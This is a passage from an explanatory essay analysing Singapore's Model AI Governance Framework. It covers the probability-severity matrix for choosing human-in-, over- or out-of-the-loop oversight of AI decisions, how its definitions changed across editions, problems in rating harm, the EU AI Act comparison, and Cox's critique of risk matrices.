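# Singapore's probability-severity matrix for deciding how much humans should oversee an AI decision

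## The matrix, the three levels of human involvement and their origin

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (the Framework) is voluntary guidance for organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions or to help staff make them. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, issued the first edition in January 2019 and the second in January 2020. To decide how much humans should oversee an AI decision, an organisation following the Framework rates how probable and how severe the harm from the decision would be, places the decision on a two-by-two grid, and then chooses one of three levels of human involvement. The levels range from a human approving every decision to the AI system acting without anyone able to overrule it.

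### Status and scope

The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is still the current text. According to one of its footnotes, the Personal Data Protection Act designates IMDA as the Commission, so the framework's two issuers, IMDA and PDPC, are legally one body.

In *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the law blog Data Protection Report noted that the Framework is not legally binding but advised organisations that deploy AI at scale to apply it, because doing so helps them show that they handle personal data accountably. PDPC also said that adopting the Framework helps organisations show this, but that it does not excuse them from existing law or from the separate rules that may apply in finance, healthcare and legal services.

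PDPC wrote the Framework for deploying organisations, which are companies and other bodies that use AI in their own operations, for example to process loan applications or run a ride-hailing app. It excluded organisations that are only updating off-the-shelf software that now contains AI. The deploying organisation makes the assessment itself, and the Framework includes no step for outside approval.

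Singapore has since added guidance for newer kinds of AI without withdrawing this text. In the public-service journal ETHOS's *Governing AI* (2025), officials described the Framework as still relevant to "Traditional AI", which they distinguished from generative AI, and confirmed that the country had no general AI law. In January 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) released a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as building on the 2020 text. Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reports that a senior minister of state told Parliament in October 2026 that existing guidelines also apply to agents, and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

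### The layout of the matrix

The Framework has four parts: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers and other stakeholders. The matrix belongs to the part on human involvement. Before using it, an organisation states its commercial goals for the AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs them against the risks, guided by its corporate values.

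The matrix has severity of harm on its vertical axis and probability of harm on its horizontal axis. Each axis has two values, low and high, which gives four cells. A decision that is unlikely to cause harm, but would cause severe harm if it did, goes in the top left cell, and one that is likely to cause minor harm goes in the bottom right. Harm here means harm to a person or another organisation from a decision the deploying organisation makes about them.

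PDPC left the meaning of "harm" and the method for rating its probability and severity to depend on context. It noted that a hospital considering a wrong diagnosis has different concerns from a clothing store considering a poor recommendation. The general grid doesn't assign a level of human involvement to any cell, so the organisation has to use its own judgement to choose one.

### The three levels

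*Human-in-the-loop* means that the AI only recommends, and a human must actively approve a recommendation before it takes effect, for instance by giving a command to proceed. PDPC gave the example of a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision on both. Under PDPC's definition, the AI must also give the human enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used, their values and weights, and the correlations among them. A system that showed the doctor only the name of a disease and an "approve" button would not meet this definition, even though the doctor's approval would still be required.

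*Human-out-of-the-loop* means that the AI carries out decisions with no human oversight of their execution and no option of override. PDPC's first example is a system that recommends products and services to people based on their demographic and behavioural profiles, and may also create new profiles. In its second example, an airline uses a machine learning model to forecast demand or likely disruptions, and a second program, a solver, uses the forecasts to optimise the flight schedule. The airline example does not quite fit the definition, because even if the solver runs without a human in the loop, the airline's staff could presumably still change a bad schedule by hand, which would be an override.

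*Human-over-the-loop*, also called human-on-the-loop, lies between the two. A human monitors or supervises the AI while it acts, and can take over when something unexpected or undesirable happens, such as the model failing. The human can also adjust parameters while the algorithm runs. In PDPC's example, a GPS system offers a driver several routes to choose from. The driver can change the parameters during the trip, for instance because of congestion, without having to reprogramme the route.

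The definitions leave open who counts as the human overseer. The doctor is a professional using the system on somebody else's behalf, while the driver is the navigation company's customer. The shopper who receives a product recommendation is also a customer and, like the driver, can ignore the system's suggestion, yet PDPC treated the shop's system as having no human in the loop at all. An organisation that counts its customers as overseers could claim human-over-the-loop without employing anybody to supervise the system. The stricter reading, that the overseer must act for the deploying organisation, is probably better because the matrix concerns decisions that an organisation makes about other people, and those people usually cannot see enough of the system to supervise it.

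### Where the terms came from

Singapore's terms for the three levels of human involvement came from the debate about autonomous weapons, by way of an American law review. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do so without human input or interaction.

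Human Rights Watch counted a weapon at the middle level, on the loop, as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was in effect out of the loop. It cited in support a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but conceded that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp.

In *The Scored Society*, the law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014) then applied the three definitions to credit scores and other automated rankings of people. They quoted the weapons definitions unchanged and argued that scoring should not proceed without expert oversight, so that a human reviewer could respond to serious concerns about a score's fairness or accuracy. They admitted that the stakes in war are far greater than those of a higher interest rate, but thought the comparison worth keeping because predictive algorithms affect more and more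 of people's lives.

Citron and Pasquale had used the same terms in arguing for human review. Singapore's PDPC turned them into a set of options, and leaving humans out of the decision is a legitimate choice where the risk is low enough.

### The discussion paper of June 2018

The terms and the matrix first appeared together in PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018). IMDA explained in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018) that the paper was meant to give a new Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data a starting point for its deliberations, and to encourage common definitions. PDPC wanted governance to be "light-touch", so that early rules would not distort the technology's development.

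The last of the paper's four stages of governance contained what PDPC called a "decision matrix", which took into account the probability and severity of harm to consumers. In a footnote, PDPC credits Citron and Pasquale for the three decision-making approaches, which it adapted from them, but not for the matrix.

In the text, PDPC works through one combination, where an organisation that rates both probability and severity as high may decide that human-in-the-loop is appropriate. PDPC cautions in a second footnote that an organisation's use of human-in-the-loop does not show that the harm is probable or severe. A firm might keep a human in charge of a harmless decision for other reasons, such as customer service.

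In the same passage, PDPC reasoned that an organisation may see no need to tell customers much about its internal processes in the high-risk case, because a human makes the final decision. By that reasoning, the people exposed to the most serious harm could receive the least information. A year later, in the first edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), PDPC instead asked organisations to communicate higher-impact decisions in a way that is easy to understand and to be transparent about the technology.

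### The editions of 2019 and 2020

The 2019 edition moved the matrix from the last stage of the process to the second of four parts, titled "Determining AI Decision-Making Model". It named the four cells of the general grid but assigned no level of human involvement to any of them. It also dropped the one pairing that the 2018 text had spelled out, which matched high probability and high severity with human-in-the-loop. Only a worked example about an online food retailer connected a rating to a level, and it concerned low severity. PDPC still told organisations to use the matrix to identify the required level of human involvement.

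PDPC published this edition for consultation and pilot use, and its *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) invited comments until 30 June. In its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), the Non-Profit Working Group on AI observed that the discussion of "decision-making models" seemed to be about adjusting human oversight in proportion to risk. The group, which included data scientists, academics and AI researchers, suggested that PDPC say so and proposed the title "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight". It also wanted the three levels to cover AI outputs that are not decisions, such as generated images, translations or candidate identities from a face recognition system.

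The 2020 edition partly met this request. PDPC renamed the part "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making", saying that the new title accurately reflected the content, though it did not attribute the change to any particular respondent. It did not take up the broader request. The levels still classify human oversight of decisions, so an organisation that runs a translation service or an image generator must work out for itself what the "decision" is.

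Several smaller changes altered what an organisation has to think about:

- In 2018 the matrix concerned harm to consumers, and in 2019 harm to an individual. In 2020 PDPC added harm to an organisation, which brings in business customers.
- In 2018 PDPC defined harm in a footnote as physical, psychological, emotional or economic. In the later editions it left the definition to each sector.
- PDPC stated in 2020 that probability and severity are not the only factors, though generally two of the more important ones, and named others in a footnote, among them whether the harm is reversible.
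- In 2019 PDPC wrote that an autonomous decision would have a greater impact in medical diagnosis than in processing a bank loan. In 2020 it compared diagnosis with a product recommendation instead, a much safer contrast, since a wrongly refused loan can do serious damage.

PDPC also softened its language. In 2019 it wrote that organisations running safety-critical systems "should ensure" that a person can assume control, with enough information from the AI to make meaningful decisions, or can shut the system down safely where control is not available. In 2020 it wrote that ensuring this "would be prudent". This was part of a general softening, in which PDPC also replaced "should" with "desirable" in its advice to consider differences in social norms between countries and to keep identifying and reviewing risks. PDPC did not list the softer wording among the 2020 edition's key changes.

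The Framework was voluntary throughout, so the change in wording did not alter any organisation's legal duties. It matters because adoption can serve as evidence of good practice. In 2019, a company running a safety-critical system that no person could take control of would have departed from a plain recommendation. Under the 2020 text, the company would only have been imprudent and could more easily present itself as aligned with the Framework.

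### The changing meaning of human-over-the-loop

The middle level changed the most. PDPC adapted it from a definition based on oversight and override, dropped both in 2018, and restored them in 2020.

| Text | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 ("on the loop") | Selects targets and delivers force | Oversees the weapon and can override it |
| PDPC, 2018 | Suggests ways to carry out a choice | Has already chosen the goal |
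| PDPC, 2019 | Executes the algorithm | Adjusts parameters during execution |
| PDPC, 2020 | Operates under supervision | Monitors, adjusts parameters and can take over |

The 2018 version barely described a middle level. Under PDPC's definitions at the time, the system made suggestions to a human in both human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop. The difference was that the over-the-loop human had already chosen the goal and wanted help only with how to reach it. That difference concerns the kind of task and has little to do with how much control the human keeps.

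The 2019 wording described a system in operation but did not require anyone to watch it. A settings menu that works while the program is running would have met the literal wording. In the 2020 edition, PDPC listed the supervisory role as a clarification. The change is substantial because a person can take over from a failing model only after noticing the failure. PDPC still did not say how attentive the supervisor has to be or how many decisions one person can reasonably supervise. It also included no equivalent of the Human Rights Watch rule that very limited supervision counts as no supervision.

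PDPC kept the GPS example in all three versions. It fit the 2018 definition exactly, since the driver names a destination and the system proposes routes. It also fit the 2019 definition, once PDPC had added the detail about altering parameters mid-trip. But the example was in some tension with the 2019 edition's chapter on customer communication, where PDPC wrote that the user of GPS navigation decides which route to take. By that edition's definition, a system that proposes while a human decides is human-in-the-loop.

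The navigation example fits the 2020 definition poorly because the system does not drive the car. The driver is in control throughout, so there is no control to take over, and a bad suggestion has no effect until the driver follows it. Separating the decisions within a trip partly solves the problem. The initial choice among routes is human-in-the-loop. After that, a modern system may recalculate the route without asking, while the driver monitors it and intervenes if the new route leads to a closed road. This is closer to supervision, though the driver must still make each turn.

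The 2019 edition contained a better illustration in its advice on keeping records, where PDPC described a self-driving car whose recorder logs when the system takes control, has a technical problem or prompts the driver to take over. The AI drives that car, and a human can take control when something goes wrong, as the 2020 definition requires.

Because of this mismatch, an organisation that reasons from the GPS example may conclude that adjustable settings amount to human-over-the-loop, whereas the definition requires someone to monitor the system and have a working means of taking control. The looser usage persists in PDPC's company illustrations of 2020. PDPC reported that Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to financial institutions, takes a human-over-the-loop approach to tuning its model, so that the model can reflect whether a customer prefers false alarms or missed cases.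 This involves adjusting parameters, and PDPC mentions no one taking control. Where the definition and the examples differ, the definition is the better guide, because PDPC revised it deliberately but carried the GPS example over from a text in which the term meant something else.

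## Defining the decision and rating the probability and severity of harm

An organisation has to decide what it is rating before it can use the matrix. PDPC starts with the commercial objective, as does the *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide that the World Economic Forum prepared with IMDA so that organisations could compare their own practices with the Framework. Its opening questions are whether the organisation has a clear purpose for the AI and whether the benefits of using it responsibly outweigh the costs. Where the costs are greater, PDPC advises organisations to consider a solution without AI, so some proposals should end before the rating begins.

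### From an objective to a decision

The matrix applies to a decision about a person or an organisation, so somebody has to name that decision before rating it. An objective such as "reduce fraud losses" is too broad to rate. A bank's fraud model might produce one score that the bank uses to block a payment, close an account or report a customer to the police. A wrong score causes very different harm in each case, and a single rating for "the fraud model" would not reflect those differences.

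The same decision can also go wrong in more than one way. A patient may die if a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, while a false alarm usually leads to a biopsy and some anxious weeks. These errors need separate ratings, partly because a hospital can often make one less frequent by changing how readily the tool reports a tumour, but doing so makes the other more frequent.

The rating also depends on the country. PDPC notes that an advertisement for gaming may be acceptable in one country and not in another, so a company that operates across borders may have to rate the same decision separately for each country. Within a single country, PDPC suggests, recommending products in an online mall or automatically approving travel insurance may carry less risk than offering algorithmic trading to sophisticated investors.

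### The people who could suffer harm

Question 3.1 of the self-assessment guide is whether the organisation has assessed the impact of the AI on the individuals and organisations it affects, for instance the "probability and/or severity of harm". The World Economic Forum offers several practices to consider under this question:

- listing all internal and external stakeholders, with the impact on each
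- assessing technical risks, for example by testing the system's integrity
- assessing risks to personal data, using PDPC's separate guide on that subject
- testing with groups of customers or members of society

All of these are optional. Question 3.1 is also looser than the matrix because of its "and/or": an organisation that had rated only severity could answer yes but could not place its decision in a cell.

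The list of stakeholders is the most useful of these practices because it includes people whom the matrix leaves out. PDPC defined both axes in terms of harm to the individual or organisation that the decision is about. Elsewhere in the guide, the World Economic Forum gives an example in which interrupting a corporate customer's transaction could have more serious consequences than interrupting a retail customer's, because it could stop a payroll. The bank's decision is about the company, but the employees who go unpaid may have no dealings with the bank. On a literal reading of the axes, their losses would not count. That can't be what anyone intended, so an organisation should rate the harm to everyone on its list.

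PDPC comes closer to this wider view in its chapter on internal governance, where it suggests that staff who manage AI risks consider who is most vulnerable, how the AI affects those people, how large the impact is and how to get their feedback. These are probably the Framework's best questions for filling in the matrix, but a reader who turns straight to the matrix will not see them.

PDPC also mentions risks to the organisation, such as damage to its commercial reputation. Management has good reason to track these, but they should not count towards the severity rating. Otherwise a harm that nobody hears about would get a lower rating than the same harm reported in the newspapers.

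### What counts as harm

PDPC left the definition of harm open, and its contrast between a hospital and a clothing store shows why a single definition would not be much use to both. A hospital has to consider that a wrong diagnosis could lead to death, injury or delayed treatment, while a wrong recommendation from a clothing store could leave a customer with an unwanted shirt and perhaps the trouble of returning it.

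"High severity" could mean high compared with everything that can happen to people, or high for the sector. If each sector uses its own scale, a clothing store might rate the worst thing it can do to a customer as high, while a hospital rates a painful but temporary side effect as low. A supermarket chain with an in-store pharmacy would then have two incompatible meanings of "high". A common scale across the organisation avoids this. It also puts nearly everything the clothing department does into the bottom row, which seems right.

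How an organisation defines harm can determine the rating before it estimates probability or severity. In its example of an online shop that recommends food, PDPC suggests that the harm could be recommendations that do not address customers' perceived needs, which is bound to be low in severity. A shop that also counted the effect of repeatedly promoting alcohol to a customer who is trying to stop drinking would have a harder decision. PDPC gives the low rating because customers ultimately choose whether to buy, but that reasoning applies less well to this customer than to most. PDPC describes the example as simple and suggests that organisations test the method on harder cases.

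An organisation could still use the four kinds of harm that PDPC named in 2018 and later dropped (physical, psychological, emotional and economic) as a starting checklist. It should add discrimination and loss of privacy, because these can wrong a person without obviously causing any of the other four.

A correct decision can also cause harm. The hospital and clothing store examples both involve wrong outputs, but the matrix covers harm that results from a decision, whether or not the decision was correct. In its chapter on communication, PDPC suggests that a lender might warn people that their credit rating may lead similar lenders to refuse them too. This can happen to someone whose rating is accurate. An organisation that measures only its error rate will miss such cases and count errors that hurt nobody.

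### Harm at group level

Some risks to individuals appear only when many people are involved. PDPC gives the example of an algorithm that recommends stocks. Even if its advice is sensible for each user alone, if enough investors follow it, they buy the same shares at the same time and push the price up, then sell together when the recommendation changes. This makes the market more volatile, and people who have never used the algorithm can lose money.

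This kind of harm, called herding, is hard to rate with the matrix. No single recommendation causes it, so a firm that rates its recommendations one by one will miss it. Even looking at them all together may not reveal the risk. If ten brokers license the same model from one supplier, each knows how many users it has, but the size of the risk depends on the total across all ten. PDPC names the problem but doesn't say how to rate it. A firm could ask what would happen if most of its competitors used the same system, and rate that scenario separately.

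Discrimination is another harm that is hard to see in a single case. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether a hiring model treats women worse than men, because that requires comparing selection rates across all applicants. PDPC therefore recommends testing models on different demographic groups. It also describes how pymetrics, a company that sells AI-based assessments of job applicants, uses the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice. Under this rule, the selection rate for a legally protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If a model selects 50 out of 100 men, it must select at least 40 out of 100 women.

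The rule is a rough one, but it has a unit, a comparison and a cut-off. PDPC provides none of these for the matrix.

### Estimating probability without a threshold

PDPC does not say where low probability ends and high probability begins, or over what period to measure it. It gives no formula for severity either. Even with perfect information, two honest organisations with identical systems could put them in different cells. (Having only two values on each axis causes further errors, which are a separate problem.)

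An organisation first needs to estimate how often harm will occur. For a system already in use, it can use complaints and records of past decisions. For a new system, it has to rely on tests or on experience with similar systems elsewhere, and tests can mislead. PDPC gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to avoid people. If everyone it meets during development wears a white lab coat, the robot may learn to avoid only people in white lab coats. The collision rate measured in the laboratory would then be far lower than the rate in a warehouse where staff wear shirts of different colours.

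Even with a reliable figure, the organisation still has to decide what the figure should describe. Suppose a bank's fraud system decides on one million card payments a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them.

| What the bank counts | Result |
|---|---|
| One payment | 0.1% chance of a wrongful block |
| One customer who makes one payment a day for a year | About 31% chance of at least one wrongful block |
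| All payments in a day | 1,000 wrongful blocks |
| All payments in a year | 365,000 wrongful blocks |

The 31% comes from 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, which assumes errors fall on customers at random. If errors keep falling on the same people, fewer customers will have a payment blocked, but those customers will have payments blocked repeatedly.

All four rows describe the same system, so a manager who wanted a low rating could choose the first row and a critic could choose the last without either departing from the Framework. Volumes on this scale are realistic. PDPC reports that the ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, or more than 7.2 million a day if that rate held around the clock.

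The probability axis should probably measure the chance that one person is harmed over a fixed period, such as a year, because the matrix concerns harm to a person and people deal with a bank more than once. The total number of errors is a poor rating on its own because it would put almost every large company in the high-probability column, even one whose customers were much safer than those of a small, careless competitor. But the assessment should still include the total, because it shows how many people may need help. For example, a bank that expects 1,000 wrongful blocks a day needs enough staff to handle the calls.

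### Average and worst-case severity

The same bank has to decide how bad a wrongful block is. Suppose that, of the 1,000 customers with a wrongly blocked payment each day, 990 use another card and lose about S$1 worth of time each. The other ten have no other card and miss a rent payment or a flight, which costs them S$2,000 each. The average loss is about S$21, which looks minor, but the worst loss is about a hundred times larger.

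The choice between the average and the worst case also changes the probability. The ordinary inconvenience is a low-severity harm that nearly a third of daily users will experience within a year, so it belongs in the bottom right cell of the matrix. A missed rent payment is much more severe but follows from only ten payments in a million, which most likely puts it in the top left. The two harms need separate entries, because combining the severity of a missed rent payment with the probability of any wrongful block would overstate how often the severe harm happens.

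### The typical person and the most vulnerable

An overall error rate can also hide how errors are distributed among customers. Suppose that 5% of the bank's payments come from recent migrants with short payment histories, and that the system wrongly blocks 1.05% of their payments but only 0.05% of everybody else's. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the migrants bear 525 of the 1,000 daily errors, and each of their payments is 21 times as likely to be wrongly blocked. They may also be more likely to have only one card, in which case each error would harm them more.

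An assessment based on the typical customer would miss all of this. PDPC suggests considering who is most vulnerable, and the World Economic Forum suggests, in a later part of the guide, testing a model's error rates on different subgroups. Both suggestions point towards rating a vulnerable group separately, but neither is part of the instructions for the matrix, and neither source explains what to do when the typical customer and the vulnerable one fall in different cells. It makes sense to use the vulnerable group's rating to decide on human oversight. The bank can then add human review for that group's payments alone, if it can identify them fairly, rather than for all one million.

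### Risk before and after safeguards

If the bank employs staff who check blocked payments and release nine out of ten wrongful blocks before the customer notices, customers experience 100 errors a day instead of 1,000. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards *inherent risk* and the risk after them *residual risk*. PDPC does not specify which one belongs on the matrix.

Using residual risk for this rating is circular. The bank finds that only 100 customers a day have a problem, rates the probability as low, concludes that the system needs no human oversight and removes the staff. The number of errors then returns to 1,000. Because the matrix is used to decide how much humans should be involved, the rating has to leave out the effect of human oversight. It can reasonably include safeguards that will stay in place regardless, such as a rule that the system never blocks payments to hospitals.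 After choosing a level of human involvement, the bank should also estimate the residual risk and check whether it is acceptable.

PDPC reports that the payments company Mastercard gives each proposed use of AI an initial risk score, identifies measures that could reduce the risk, and sends high-risk projects to a Governance Council, while low-risk projects go ahead without that review. PDPC doesn't make clear whether the proposed measures can move a project from high risk to low. If so, a project could avoid review because of safeguards that no reviewer has examined.

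The right unit, period and thresholds can differ between organisations. Writing them down before calculating anything makes it much harder for an organisation to choose the ones that give the most convenient result.

### The organisation as judge of its own risk

The main weakness of the method is that the deploying organisation has an incentive to rate harm too low, since a low rating usually lets it automate more and pay fewer reviewers. The organisation defines the harm, estimates its probability and severity, chooses the thresholds and weighs the outcome against its own commercial objectives, guided by its own corporate values. It is not required to involve the people who would suffer the harm. PDPC and the World Economic Forum both suggest ways to hear from them, but an organisation can skip these and still present itself as following the Framework. Testing with customers would also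 miss some of the people most at risk, such as rejected loan applicants, who never become customers.

PDPC's principles are in some tension with this weighing. One of its two guiding principles is that AI should be human-centric, so organisations should put people's safety and well-being first when they design and use it. It is hard to see how people's interests can come first if they are weighed against lower costs. The self-assessment guide gives the company's interests even more weight. The subjects it suggests for a code of ethics on AI include regulatory risk, public relations risk, costs and internal resources, all of which are the company's own concerns.

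Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), researchers at Singapore Management University, raise a broader version of this worry in *Governing intelligence*. They describe Singapore's approach as "quasi-regulation", in which the government influences businesses to comply without making formal rules. They consider it flexible but doubt whether it will provide enough protection as AI spreads, and suggest that stronger accountability measures might help. They were writing about the whole voluntary system, with particular attention to generative AI, and did not examine the matrix. But their doubt applies to the matrix with some force, because an outsider who sees only the word "low" cannot reconstruct the choices behind that rating.

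Defenders of the Framework can point first to the records it recommends. PDPC wants any departure from an organisation's core values to be a conscious decision with a documented rationale. It also recommends a written risk impact assessment, which the organisation reviews periodically and can use to answer challenges from individuals, other businesses and regulators. Writing down reasons makes people more careful. A manager who has to write "we rated this as low because we averaged over all customers" may notice the problem. But the Framework gives a rejected applicant no right to read these records.

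Periodic review helps correct honest mistakes in the ratings. The World Economic Forum suggests setting alerts for when a model's performance deteriorates or its incoming data drifts away from the data it learned from, and reassessing severity as social norms change. PDPC also encourages organisations to open channels for complaints, and considers it reasonable to offer human review where a fully autonomous decision may have a material effect on a consumer. Complaints let people object, though only after the decision, and let the organisation replace a guessed probability of harm with an observed one. But people complain only when they know that something went wrong. Customers notice a blocked payment at once, while an applicant who never received a job advertisement doesn't know to complain.

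The law binds organisations whether or not they follow the Framework. Allen and colleagues point out that Singapore has no product liability laws, but people who suffer injury, property damage or financial loss can sue under the general law of contract and negligence. Some statutes also cover particular uses of AI, such as the Road Traffic Act and the Health Products Act. An organisation that underrates a serious harm may therefore be held liable later. This gives a hospital good reason to rate harm carefully, because a wrong diagnosis can lead to an expensive lawsuit. It gives organisations less reason to do so when nobody is likely to sue, as with herding or when a thousand people each lose S$1.

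Flexibility is a better argument for some parts of the method than for others. Allen and colleagues note that legislation with hard prohibitions and conditions is probably the most difficult way to regulate AI well, partly because AI is so hard to define. Hospitals and clothing stores need different definitions of harm. But this doesn't explain why PDPC could not ask every organisation to state its own thresholds in advance, or to consult at least some of the people at risk, since neither request would force hospitals and stores to use the same numbers.

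An organisation can also assign the rating to people who do not benefit from the result. The World Economic Forum suggests having one team oversee the AI's methods and deployment and a separate team validate them. Under its proposal, if serious concerns arose, neither team could end the project on its own; they could only test further.

Letting a company rate the risk of its own AI decisions is reasonable for a shop that recommends shirts, where a wrong rating does little harm and customers can go elsewhere. It is much harder to defend for loans and jobs, where the applicant has little choice and the company has a direct interest in the result.

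### The EU AI Act's fixed categories

Like the matrix, the European Union's AI Act considers both the probability of harm and its severity. The definition of risk on the European Commission's *Article 3* page combines the two, and it has no numerical thresholds either. But EU legislators have taken part of that judgement away from companies by deciding which uses count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Either it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under the EU product safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or it has a use listed in Annex III. That list begins with biometrics, including remote identification of people, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, and the National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement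 and critical infrastructure among its other areas.

European law rates PDPC's two examples much as the matrix does. Diagnostic software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment. *Risk levels*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions among the many uses that present no particular risk. The two systems differ more over loans. A Singaporean lender may assess its own credit model and conclude that the risk is low, whereas a European lender starts from a category set by law.

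Even in Europe, a provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) may decide for itself that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It may do so only under certain conditions, for example if the system performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already completed. A system that profiles people never qualifies, which rules out most credit scoring. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the assessment to the authorities on request. An organisation may write a similar document under Singapore's Framework, but nobody can use the Framework to demand it.

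The exception depends on the phrase "significant risk". The European Parliament's negotiating text, available from Digital Policy Alert, defined it by severity, intensity, probability and duration, together with the ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group. The final Act does not include this definition, which would have explicitly covered group-level harm. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May.

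The Act also handles the unit of assessment better. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, some deployers of high-risk systems must describe how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harms those groups face. A bank that had to report one million uses a day alongside its 0.1% error rate would be unlikely to overlook the 1,000 daily errors. The Act only partly answers the complaint that the people at risk have no voice, because a deployer can name the affected groups without consulting them.

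These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It kept the documentation and registration duties for providers who rate a listed system as not high-risk, but shortened the information they must register. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such changes, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never substantially redesigns it could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

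## What is lost when harm is rated only high or low

An organisation loses information when it replaces its estimates of probability and severity with "high" or "low", even if it has named the decision, fixed its units and thresholds in advance, and made both estimates honestly. Risk managers call such grids *risk matrices* and have used them for decades in fields such as oil drilling and defence, usually with more than two values on each axis. Most of the evidence about them therefore comes from outside AI, but much of it is arithmetic that applies to any grid.

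### Cox's argument

The best-known case against risk matrices is risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He noted that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He compared the ratings with *expected harm* (probability multiplied by severity) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

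Very different risks can share a cell. Suppose both axes of PDPC's matrix run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst harm the organisation considers, and the line between low and high is at 0.5. Expected harm in the high-high cell then ranges from 0.25 to 1, a fourfold difference. The ratio can be much larger in the top left cell, for unlikely but severe harm. A hospital that counts both death and a broken hip as severe would put a one-in-a-million chance of killing a patient in the same cell as a 40% chance of breaking the patient's hip.

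Cox also showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Take two decisions:

| | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Low probability, high severity |
| Case B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High probability, high severity |

Case A has about 41% more expected harm than Case B, and it misses the high-high cell only because its probability is slightly below the cutoff for high. An organisation with one reviewer to spare would still probably assign that person to Case B, because it is high on both axes.

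Moving the cut-offs doesn't solve this. With both at 0.4, Cases A and B both fall in the high-high cell, but a decision with probability 0.39 and severity 0.95 (expected harm 0.37) now ranks below one with 0.41 on both axes (expected harm 0.17). The problem is that the cells have straight borders, while decisions with equal expected harm lie along a curve, because halving the probability of a harm offsets doubling its severity.

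Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains Cox's conditions for a risk matrix's ratings to agree with the underlying quantities. One is that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom category. PDPC's grid meets this condition, because any decision in the high-high cell has a greater expected harm than any in the low-low cell. Another is that a small increase in probability and severity should not move a risk directly from the bottom category to the top one. No two-by-two grid can meet this condition. If each axis runs from 0 to 1 and is split at 0.5, a decision with 0.49 on both axes is low-low and one with 0.51 on both is high-high, although their expected harms are 0.24 and 0.26.

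PDPC tells organisations to use the matrix to identify how much human involvement they need, and it is hard to do that without treating some cells as more dangerous than others. The matrix can therefore put cases in the wrong order, even though PDPC never ranks the cells or tells anyone to multiply probability by severity. A hospital may reasonably reject expected harm as the standard and care more about one death than about many small injuries that add up to the same total. That would make the reversal worse, since Case A is the more severe of the two.

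### How often the order is wrong

A reversal is less worrying if it is rare. Suppose an organisation picks two decisions at random, with every combination of probability and severity equally likely and both cut-offs at 0.5. If it treats high-high as the worst cell, low-low as the best, and the two mixed cells as in between, the results are as follows:

| Cells of the two decisions | Share of pairs | Order implied by the cells |
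|---|---|---|
| The same cell | 25% | None |
| The two mixed cells | 12.5% | None |
| High-high and low-low | 12.5% | Always right |
| High-high and a mixed cell | 25% | Wrong about 2% of the time |
| Low-low and a mixed cell | 25% | Wrong about 17% of the time |

The matrix gives the right answer for about 58% of pairs, the wrong one for about 5%, and no answer for more than a third. That's better than Cox's criticism might suggest, although the user can be certain from the cells alone for only one pair in eight. Most of the errors involve the low-low cell. These are probably the worst errors, because an organisation is likely to stop examining a decision once it has rated it low on both axes.

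The results get much worse when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more likely harms tend to be milder. This pattern is common because organisations usually fix or abandon a system that often causes severe harm, which leaves them with frequent small problems and rare large ones.

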